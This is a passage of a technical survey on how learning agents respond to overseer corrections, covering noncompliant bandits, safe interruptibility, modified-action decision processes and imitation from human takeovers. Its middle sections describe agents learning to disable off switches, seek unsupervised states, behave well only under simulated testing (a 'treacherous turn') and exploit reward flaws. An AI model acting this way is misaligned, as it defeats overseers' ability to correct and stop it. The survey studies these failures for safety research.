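- *Chosen* credits the recommended treatment, like the proposed-action record.
- *Actual* credits the treatment taken, like the executed-action record.
- *Comply* updates only when the two agree, like dropping the corrected steps.

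The usual regret guarantees hold for Chosen, because a learner that ignores compliance faces an ordinary bandit problem. But Chosen can learn slowly when many patients ignore the recommendation, because the rewards for two recommendations are then similar even if the treatments differ greatly. Actual avoids this dilution when the outcome depends only on the treatment and nobody does the opposite of what the learner recommends.

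Actual can fail when patients' choices are related to their health. Della Penna and colleagues describe a harmful treatment that rich, healthy patients always take and poorer patients take only on prescription. In their simulation, half the patients are rich, and the treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome from 1 to 0.75 for rich patients and from 0.5 to 0.25 for poor ones. A learner that prescribes it half the time would see good outcomes in about 58% of the patients who took it and 50% of those who didn't. However often the learner prescribes the treatment, average outcomes are never worse among those who take it. Comply gives both options a value of 0.5, while Chosen correctly values not prescribing (0.625) above prescribing (0.5). Actual and Comply can therefore have linear regret, and both performed much worse than Chosen in the simulation.

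The paper offers two algorithms that use compliance data without giving up the guarantee. *HierarchicalBandit* runs one learner for each of the three protocols and a fourth that chooses which of the three to follow. Since one of the three uses Chosen, the combination can't do much worse than an ordinary bandit in the long run. Its regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, apart from factors that depend on the number of treatments.

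*ThompsonBounded* builds on Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, draws a sample from it and picks the action that would be best if that sample were true. A Thompson sampler using Chosen draws two samples. If the same treatment is best under both, the algorithm chooses it, and otherwise it follows HierarchicalBandit. As the sampler becomes more certain, its draws agree more often and the compliance data have less influence. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

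The researchers tested both on data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded compliance and survival after 14 days for 19,422 patients. They simulated trials of 10,000 patients each and counted how many more survived than would have under random assignment. HierarchicalBandit gained 9.2 survivors (95% interval 8.3 to 10.0) and ThompsonBounded gained 8.9 (8.1 to 9.7). Thompson sampling, the best method that ignored compliance, gained 7.9 (7.2 to 8.7), so the intervals overlap. Actual did better than all three on these data, despite having no guarantee. The simulation also assumed that patients who didn't comply took another of the trial's treatments, which may make a record of the treatment taken look more informative than it was.

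*Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) models the overrides directly. Its learner estimates how often each proposal leads to each executed action and, separately, how much each executed action earns. The paper also covers silent corrections, where the learner sees only its proposal and the reward and has to infer which action was executed. Such data have more than one explanation. If two proposals earn 0.55 and 0.45 on average, the environment may be executing them faithfully, or the actions may be worth 0.75 and 0.25, with an overseer swapping them 40% of the time.

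The table gives the mean regret in two of their simulated settings. In one, the environment usually executed the proposal, and in the other it usually executed the opposite.

| Learner | Usually executed | Usually reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling on proposals | 24.6 | 19.5 |
| Dropping overridden rounds | 4.6 | 233.6 |
| Modelling visible overrides | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Inferring hidden overrides | 14.2 | 18.9 |

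Visible overrides were clearly useful here. The figures for hidden overrides come from a version that explored at random for the first 40 rounds in each situation, and its results varied widely between runs.

These results do not apply when the overseer has private information, because Stirn and Jebara assume that the reward depends only on the executed action and what the learner can see. In the wet-road example with a reward of 4 for driving fast in the dry, their learner would combine the executed-action values of 4 and 3 with the override rate of one half. It would value proposing "fast" at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and proposing "slow" at 3. The true values are 3 for "fast" and 3.5 for "slow", so the extra information would make it propose the wrong action.

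### What to recommend and what works

A learner with an informed overseer could aim to find either the best proposal to make while the overseer is present or the action that would work best without one. On the original wet road, the best proposal is "fast" and the best action without an overseer is "slow".

Kallus (2017) shows in *Instrument-Armed Bandits* that minimizing one kind of regret can mean failing to minimize another. *Intent-to-treat regret* compares the learner's results with those of the best fixed assignment. *Compliers' regret* counts only the people who would take whatever treatment they were assigned, and compares their results with those of the best treatment for them.

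One of Kallus's examples has three treatments. Five eighths of the patients comply, and their rewards from the three treatments are 1, −1 and 0. The other patients take treatment 1 if assigned to 1 or 2, for a reward of −4, and treatment 2 if assigned to 3, for a reward of 0. Assigning treatment 3 gives an average reward of 0, while assigning treatment 1 gives 5/8 × 1 − 3/8 × 4 = −7/8. The best assignment is therefore treatment 3, even though every complier would do better with treatment 1. Kallus proves that when the best assignment differs from the compliers' best treatment in this way, at least one of the two kinds of regret grows linearly under any algorithm.

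To learn which treatment works, he uses the assignment as an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing which treatment people take. Let *P* be a table of the probabilities that each assignment leads to each treatment, *g* the average reward for each assignment and *μ* the average reward each treatment would earn if everyone took it. Under one further assumption,

*g* = *P μ*, and so *μ* = *P*⁻¹ *g*

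provided that *P* has an inverse. The assumption, called *homogeneity*, is that the average difference between two treatments is the same for people who comply and people who don't. With this assumption and suitable settings, two of his algorithms keep compliers' regret to logarithmic growth.

The method works on a road where rain takes 6 points off either speed, so that fast driving earns 10 or 4 and slow driving earns 5 or −1. Proposing "fast" to the overseer earns (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5 on average, and proposing "slow" earns 2. Half of the "fast" proposals lead to fast driving, so

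4.5 = 0.5 × *μ*(fast) + 0.5 × 2

which gives *μ*(fast) = 7. This is the correct average of 10 and 4, even though nobody drove fast in the rain.

On the original road the same calculation fails. The equation becomes 6 = 0.5 × *μ*(fast) + 0.5 × 3.5, so *μ*(fast) comes out as 8.5, but its true value is −5. The estimated advantage of driving fast, 8.5 − 3.5 = 5, is correct for dry roads, where the overseer lets the proposal through, but it gives no information about wet roads. Homogeneity fails because the overseer correctly steps in where driving fast would do harm.

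*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that designers should choose the goal before the algorithm. It distinguishes the value of a recommendation under the present arrangement from the value of a treatment under direct control, and treats reliable statistical reporting as a third goal. In its simplest example, two treatments are equally likely to be the right one for each patient, and only the clinician knows which is right. One recommendation leaves the decision to the clinician, and the other leads to a default treatment. The first always produces the right treatment and earns 1, while no fixed treatment can earn more than 1/2 on average.

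His algorithm, BRACE, tries recommendations uniformly at random until the data separate the best policy from the rest. When the goal is to learn about treatments, it inverts the compliance table only once the estimates are precise enough for a stable result. Until then, it reports the full range of possible values.

Della Penna tested BRACE and other methods in small simulations, running each simulation ten times. In one, learners that attributed outcomes to the treatment taken settled on a recommendation with a value of 0.66, although the best had a value of 0.81. In another, the best recommendation had a value of 0.69 and the best directly controlled treatment had a value of 0.90, which would be a reason to change the arrangement. Where recommendations hardly affected which treatment people received, the BRACE versions did not name a best treatment, while other methods chose the wrong one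 in 10% to 70% of runs. This caution led to higher regret on easy problems. In one of these, BRACE had a regret of 167 when looking for the best recommendation, compared with 0.95 for a simple learner that attributed outcomes to the treatment taken.

BRACE's check protects against unstable arithmetic but not against a failure of homogeneity. With enough data from the original wet road, the compliance table would pass the check and the algorithm would still assign driving fast a value of about 8.5.

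In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) optimise recommendations to human drivers for the average result after the driver responds, a goal that suits an overseer who will stay. Their algorithm learns from past responses, with noise added to protect the drivers' privacy. In simulations of one car following another, it did better than a method that ignored compliance. They assume that the loss depends only on the driver's action and a known, fixed situation, so the driver has no hidden reason for departing from the advice that also affects the result.

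### When a model mistakes its own action for evidence

A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Engineers can train one on records of an expert's actions and observations, then let it act by generating the next action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when the expert knew something that the records omit.

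Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

The model now picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the series. In the training records, an opened box always contained the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own guess as if an informed expert had made it.

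They fix the calculation by treating the model's action as an intervention, written do(*a*). Let θ stand for the hidden fact and *o* for the observation that follows the action. The two ways of updating beliefs about θ are

*P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*a* | θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

*P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to sum to one. The second formula leaves out *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action if θ were true. That factor is useful evidence about an expert's action but irrelevant to an action the model chose without knowing θ. The model can still learn from the action's result.

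The researchers also simulated a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being best, then tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best rises to about 0.33, because the choice counts more in the arm's favor than the failure counts against it. With the second formula, the probability falls to about 0.08.

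Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The model that treated its actions as interventions explored more and mostly chose the best arm by the end of each run. The sample is tiny, but the results match the calculation.

### Logs that hide who acted

An informed overseer acts as the expert, so its corrections are evidence of what it knows. If the overseer changes "fast" to "slow", the road is certainly wet. If the robot itself proposes "slow", the chance of a wet road is still one half. A log that lists only the executed action mixes the two cases, so the chance of a wet road given "slow" is two thirds, which is wrong for both. The same mixture gave driving slow a value of 3.

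An uncorrected proposal can also be evidence of what the overseer knows. The robot chooses its speed without seeing the road, but the overseer lets it drive fast only when the road is dry, so every "fast" in the log happened on a dry road. A sequence model trained on that log would learn to associate driving fast with dry roads and a reward of 10. Without the overseer, the model could choose "fast", treat that choice as evidence that the road is dry, and predict a reward of 10 when the average is −5.

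To avoid this, the log has to record who selected each action and whether an overseer approved it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary symbol and its intervened version as different symbols. In a conversation, this means distinguishing the words a person wrote from the words the model generated. The distinction makes learning harder because it increases the number of possible histories. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, or 64 if each symbol may also be an intervention.

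They also propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the action they would have taken, and the training program scores the model's prediction against it. The episode continues from the action the model took. Over many episodes, the model learns that its own choices carry no information about the hidden fact, because they do not depend on it.

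The method needs an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. If the model learns only from a log of old demonstrations, its action may differ from the recorded one, and then the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues point out that no amount of recorded data removes the problem without assumptions about the hidden fact. They expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

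*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training on the log first and correcting the delusion afterwards. Learning the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, takes a large amount of data, which existing records can supply. Further online training on the correct distribution of actions given what the model can observe then removes the delusion with much less data.

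## Whether learning should ignore the overseer or adapt to it

An overseer sometimes intervenes for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it back, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is then 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

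The robot's estimate is correct if the overseer counts as part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong instead want the learner to treat interventions as external to the task. They also worry that if the robot loses reward when someone presses a stop button, it may learn to disable the button, which would be worse than neglecting boxes.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, with three parts. An initiation function *I*(*s*), between 0 and 1, determines whether the situation calls for an interruption. An *interruption policy* π_INT supplies the actions while it lasts. A number θₜ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at time *t*. An agent whose own policy is π then behaves according to

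INT(π)(*a* | *s*) = θₜ *I*(*s*) π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θₜ *I*(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

If someone presses the stop button at the junction and θₜ is 0.9, the robot waits nine times out of ten and otherwise follows its own policy. So θₜ measures how reliably the robot responds to the button, not how often people press it.

A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θₜ rising to 1 still allows the agent's own policy to become optimal for the uninterrupted task. The agent must end up acting as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have before. The strong version requires the shortfall from the optimal value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

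The probability θ has to start below 1 because the agent must keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it will if exploration and θ follow suitable schedules. After *n* visits to a state, the agent explores at random with probability *c*/√*n*, and θ is 1 − *c′*/√*n*, where *c* and *c′* are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of an uninterrupted random move is then at least *cc′*/*n*. The sum of these chances over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries each action infinitely often.

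They grow very slowly, though. With both constants at 1 and an overseer who wants to interrupt on every visit, the first 10,000 visits to a state would include about ten uninterrupted random moves, and the first million about 14. At the junction, some of those moves would be real crossings. The guarantee therefore needs an overseer that sometimes fails, which a safety filter is supposed never to do.

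Q-learning has the property as long as it records the executed action and explores enough, because its target doesn't depend on θ. Interruptions affect how often each estimate is updated, but not the value it converges to.

Sarsa doesn't have the property, because its target uses the action the agent takes next, which may come from the interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step but takes the agent through a second state, where an interruption forces it to earn 0. The other action earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Without interruptions, repeating the first action is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and repeating the second is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid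 interruption by staying in the first state.

The repaired version, *Safe Sarsa*, is the same rule as Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent follows the best policy for the first model on a fixed list that fits its experience so far, with occasional bursts of random exploration. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must resist being shut down. They leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They also don't cover scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., which the agent ought to prepare for.

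*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach requires a state space that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The problem arises because the proofs treat an interruption as a replaced action. If a shutdown instead appears to the learner as an event in the environment, such as an early end to the episode, the lost reward is part of the task, and Q-learning will avoid the shutdown like any other bad outcome.

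### Several learners, and dropping the interrupted steps

The problem gets harder when agents learn from each other's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a collision. Both cars earn a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close. Bob's car learns to tailgate because that stops Adam from braking. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not solve the problem.

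With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the optimality requirement with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which has two conditions. Every agent must keep exploring while θ rises to 1, and the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, the state and the action, must not depend on θ.

Q-learning satisfies this if each agent observes the executed actions of all the others. If each agent sees only its own action, Q-learning fails even in a simple game where two agents each play 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second also prefers 1, it plays 0 only during uninterrupted exploration, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). The first agent's reward for playing 0 therefore depends on how often the second is interrupted.

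The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to drop that step from everyone's data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that rewards and next states in the remaining steps have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. The proof assumes that the interruption carries no information about the outcome beyond what the state and the agents' actions provide. An overseer who interrupts after seeing ice that the agents can't see would break this assumption.

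The exploration requirement is also more demanding with multiple agents. One of the paper's schedules for m agents sets θ to 1 − c′/n^(1/m), where n is the number of visits. With ten agents and c′ at 1, a stop command would still fail about a quarter of the time after a million visits. The schedule is designed for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and according to the paper, faster schedules should work in practice.

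Dropping too much data can make the agent seek out interruptions. In the example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, action *b* has an average reward of 1/2 and action *a* has an average of 1/3. Action *a* can lead to a state where the overseer always interrupts, and the designer deletes every episode that contains an interruption. The remaining episodes with *a* average 2/3, so the learner switches to *a*, which makes interruptions more likely. Because the interruption depended on where the action had led, deleting those episodes removed the bad outcomes of *a* from the data. Dropping only the interrupted steps would have kept the earlier move into that state.

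For a policy gradient, dropping the corrected steps has the same flaw as the importance weights discussed earlier. At the junction, without a baseline, the two methods give exactly the same gradient. Designers still drop corrected steps, though. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains drones with PPO while a supervisor sometimes takes control, and it stores every transition but masks the overridden ones out of the actor's update.

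### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt generalise this framework. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra component, *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The overseer can respond to the whole policy, not just the current proposal. For example, it could test the policy in a simulator or inspect the activity inside the agent's neural network. A fixed rule *F*(*s*, *a*) can't represent either kind of oversight.

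There are several standard ways to define what a learner is looking for, and in an ordinary decision process they all lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt show that they come apart once something modifies the actions. The first objective, *reward maximisation*, compares whole policies by the total reward they bring:

choose π to maximise E [ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

Evolution strategies work this way. They try out variations of a policy and keep the changes that score well, without looking at individual steps. The second objective, *Bellman optimality*, is the one behind Q-learning:

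*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *a* is the executed action. *P*_A appears nowhere in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. The third objective, *policy value*, is the one behind Sarsa:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

This equation has a virtual reading, in which *a′* comes from π, and an empirical reading, in which it comes from *P*_A.

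Suppose the delivery robot is at its depot and can either take a side street, which is worth 2, or drive to the junction. Driving there earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The overseer at the junction now turns almost every detour into "wait" as well, but it has let through enough detours for the robot to learn that a detour earns 4. With Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, the robot values the drive at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it goes to the junction, has to wait, and gets a discounted return of about 0.9. With empirical Sarsa, it values the drive at about 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and takes the side street. If it does reach the junction, it still proposes the detour, because it has learned a value of 4 for the detour and 1 for waiting.

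| Objective | Example | Allows for later corrections | Allows for correction of the current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt describe the incentives that each kind of adaptation creates. An agent that takes later corrections into account has a reason to steer towards states with less oversight, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. An agent that takes correction of its current action into account has a reason to choose actions, or even shape its own network, so that the overseer lets it proceed.

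Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the best policy for the unmodified world if every action takes effect infinitely often in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In one counterexample, the overseer replaces action 3 with a bad action only when the policy is certain to choose action 3. Otherwise, action 3 is worth more than the next best action, which is worth 2, so the learner moves towards always choosing action 3. Once it does, the value of action 3 drops to −0.8 and the learner moves away again.

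Whether the modifications can affect the numbers an algorithm learns from is a better guide to how it responds to them than whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had linked the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to that second distinction. In these results, however, virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ both from virtual Sarsa and from each other.

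A policy can adapt to corrections without observing them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show this in *Discovering Agents* by redrawing Langlois and Everitt's diagram. In the new diagram, the agent can't observe the modification when it decides, but training still adjusts its decision rule to the way modifications work. An agent could therefore learn to evade silent corrections even if none of its inputs indicate when they happen. Kenton and colleagues also warn against inferring incentives from such diagrams, because two systems with different incentives can have the same diagram. This doesn't affect the results for Q-learning and Sarsa, which follow from the equations.

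### The off switch, the whisky and the simulated test

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on three small tasks, two of which they adapted from Leike and colleagues.

In the off-switch task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 and loses 1 for every step. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by first detouring over a button that disables the interruption. The designers want it to leave the button alone.

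In the whisky task, the goal is again worth 50, and a flask of whisky on the direct route is worth 5. After drinking it, the agent moves at random most of the time, which makes the goal hard to reach. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, in which the random moves tended to lead away from the goal.

The third task is meant to represent an overseer that tests the agent in a simulator. The agent first chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In simulation, the reward is 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before any real job, the overseer runs the agent's policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the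 overseer aborts the real job and the agent loses 3.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

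In the simulated-oversight task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are caught by the overseer every time they reach reality. With a one-in-ten chance of a swap, they average 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa's value estimates account for being caught in reality, so it chooses the simulator and averages 0.6. A policy that always did honest work in reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies average 2.7 because they behave well in the simulator and exploit the flaw in reality.

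Langlois and Everitt compare this last policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while observed so that people will trust it with more. They argue that the two agents that earn the least reward are preferable, because their attempts to cheat show the overseer that the reward function is flawed.

In the other two tasks, every algorithm got one right and the other wrong. Both tasks have the same form to the learner, because something replaces its actions after it enters a certain cell. Algorithms that allow for the replacement press the button and avoid the whisky, while the others leave the button alone and drink. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa was less stable than it appears in the table, since some runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate used in that task.

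### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs apply to learners that keep a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update for one state also changes its estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest sampling more of the training data from moments long after the last interruption, but they leave networks to future work.

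Leike and colleagues had already trained two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN), on the original tasks. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. Rainbow's indifference depended on which action it recorded. When the agent proposed "left" in the interruption cell, the overseer executed "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change the program so that it updated the value of "up". In the whisky task, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update avoided it.

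The outcome also depended on a setting that seems to have little to do with oversight. Deep-learning agents often use *n-step returns*, which add up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate. With *n* = 3 the target is

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ³ max *Q*(*s*ₜ₊₃, *a′*)

The second and third rewards come from actions that may have been replaced, so the modifications affect the target. With *n* = 3, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues used *n* = 1 in their main experiments.

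By the same reasoning, recording the executed action doesn't make A2C or PPO ignore an overseer. Their advantage estimates add up rewards over many later steps, and the critic's values come from supervised runs, so these algorithms learn which states lead to corrections whichever action the designer stores. A2C's use of the button fits this explanation, but A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs per task, which made the results look more consistent than they were.

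Policy-search methods remain poorly understood. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one extra experiment, with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 and an environment that favours the actions the policy makes least likely. Choosing at random would earn 0. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46, while evolution strategies learned to propose mostly the worst one and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, less than any of the others.

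In an informal experiment, Möhn used Q-learning and a version of Sarsa to train agents to balance a pole on a cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved too far to the right. The cart's average position shifted left with both algorithms, from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each interruption ended the episode instead of replacing the action, and so became part of the task. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, but a designer could easily lose the guarantee in the same way.

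### What each kind of blindness costs

To make a learner indifferent to its overseer, a designer needs to record the executed action and use an update that assumes the agent will make its own choices from then on, as in one-step Q-learning or Safe Sarsa. The learner then has no reason to disable an off switch, but also no reason to avoid whisky, worn gears or anything else that will make its later actions go wrong. If the same Q-learning robot instead records the action it proposed, it learns what its proposals lead to and will avoid both the damage and the overseer.

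A designer who can tell what changed an action can treat each cause differently. Langlois and Everitt suggest treating damage as part of the world and oversight as a modified action. The program would record the proposed action when whisky or a faulty motor changed it, and the executed action when the overseer did. They predict that Q-learning would then avoid the whisky, though they did not run the experiment. This approach works only if the modification depends solely on the state and the policy's choice there. It also requires a log that identifies the cause of each change, but after a silent correction the learner may have only an unexplained difference between two actions, or no sign of a difference at all.

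Without such a log, the choice depends largely on whether the reward function is right. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is. If so, the agent has nothing to learn about the goal from corrections, and it learns the task its owners intended by ignoring them. The warehouse robot would keep going out for boxes, and people would keep carrying it inside when it rained.

Now suppose the designer of the delivery robot forgot about the danger to pedestrians, so the reward function gives 10 for crossing instead of −20. The overseer blocks nine crossings in ten. A Q-learning robot that records executed actions learns from the unblocked crossings that crossing is worth 10, so it keeps proposing to cross on every visit. It averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and each crossing the overseer fails to block puts people at risk. A robot that records its proposals learns that proposing to cross is worth 1.9,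 so it takes the detour for 4. Adapting to the overseer makes this robot safer and earns it more reward.

The advantage disappears if there is a second, unsupervised junction one step further away. The adapting robot values the supervised junction at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the unsupervised one at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it drives to the unsupervised junction and crosses. The robot that ignores corrections values them at 9 and 8.1, so it keeps going to the supervised junction. There the overseer can stop it nine times out of ten, and anyone who reads the log will notice that it always tries to cross.

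An indifferent agent needs an overseer who can keep correcting it indefinitely, and preferably someone who reviews its proposed actions and fixes the reward function. If the agent adapts instead, the oversight must have no gaps, because the agent will learn to exploit any gap that increases its reward. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Penalizing corrected actions gives the agent more reason to behave well under supervision, but also more reason to escape it.

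Engineers can protect the stop mechanism itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. That would deal with the button in the off-switch task, but it wouldn't stop the delivery robot from driving to the other junction, or Bob's car from following so closely that Adam is afraid to brake.

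For the same reason, a drop in corrections is ambiguous. In the balancing tasks of the earlier benchmark, the overseer checked every step, so fewer corrections meant safer proposals. In a larger environment with uneven supervision, the number would also fall if the agent had learned which parts were unsupervised.

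## Learning from human takeovers

A *takeover* is a stretch of steps in which a person controls the system in place of the agent. A person who drives the robot along the detour keeps it from crossing the junction, as a stop button would, and also demonstrates a better choice. The actions executed during the takeover may therefore be worth copying. Copying them needs no reward function, so the designer wouldn't cause harm by forgetting to include pedestrians in one. The result depends on how well the person acts and on what the designer does with the steps around the takeover.

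### DAgger

The simplest way to copy a person is *behavioural cloning*. An expert performs the task, a program records each state with the expert's action, and a policy learns to predict the action from the state. The policy makes small mistakes, which lead it into states the expert never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert it copies. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in states the expert visits. Over *T* steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100, the most that any run could cost.

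Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner carries out the task with its current policy. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the learner's with probability β at each step, and β shrinks from round to round.
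3. For every state visited, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues report that setting β to zero after the first round often works best. The learner's own action then always takes effect, and the expert's action is only recorded as training data. In a silent correction, by contrast, the overseer's action takes effect but may never reach the data. A DAgger entry also contains no reward or next state, so the designer doesn't have to decide which action to credit for an outcome.

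With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about *uT*ε, leaving out a constant, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner visits and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, the same 1% error over 100 steps adds about 2. The guarantee is much weaker when a single mistake can ruin the whole run, because *u* may then be as large as *T*.

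### Giving the expert the controls

DAgger is demanding for a human expert. A robot that acts 20 times a second produces 600 states in half a minute, and Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a person would have to estimate the right motor command for each one. Labelling during the run is also awkward. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) write in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the machine responds, so if their commands take effect only some of the time, the controls seem to lag and they start to overcorrect.

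Kelly and colleagues therefore let the expert decide who is in control. In *human-gated DAgger*, the expert watches the robot, takes over when it enters an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and then returns control. Only the expert's steps become labels:

*D* = { (*o*ₜ, expert's action at time *t*) : the expert is in control at time *t* }

The symbol *o*ₜ stands for the robot's observation, which may contain less than the expert can see, so an overseer's private information is still a problem. Otherwise the record is straightforward, because the recorded action is also the executed one. Human-gated DAgger keeps only the corrected steps, which some reward-based learners drop, and so discards the proposals that made the expert step in.

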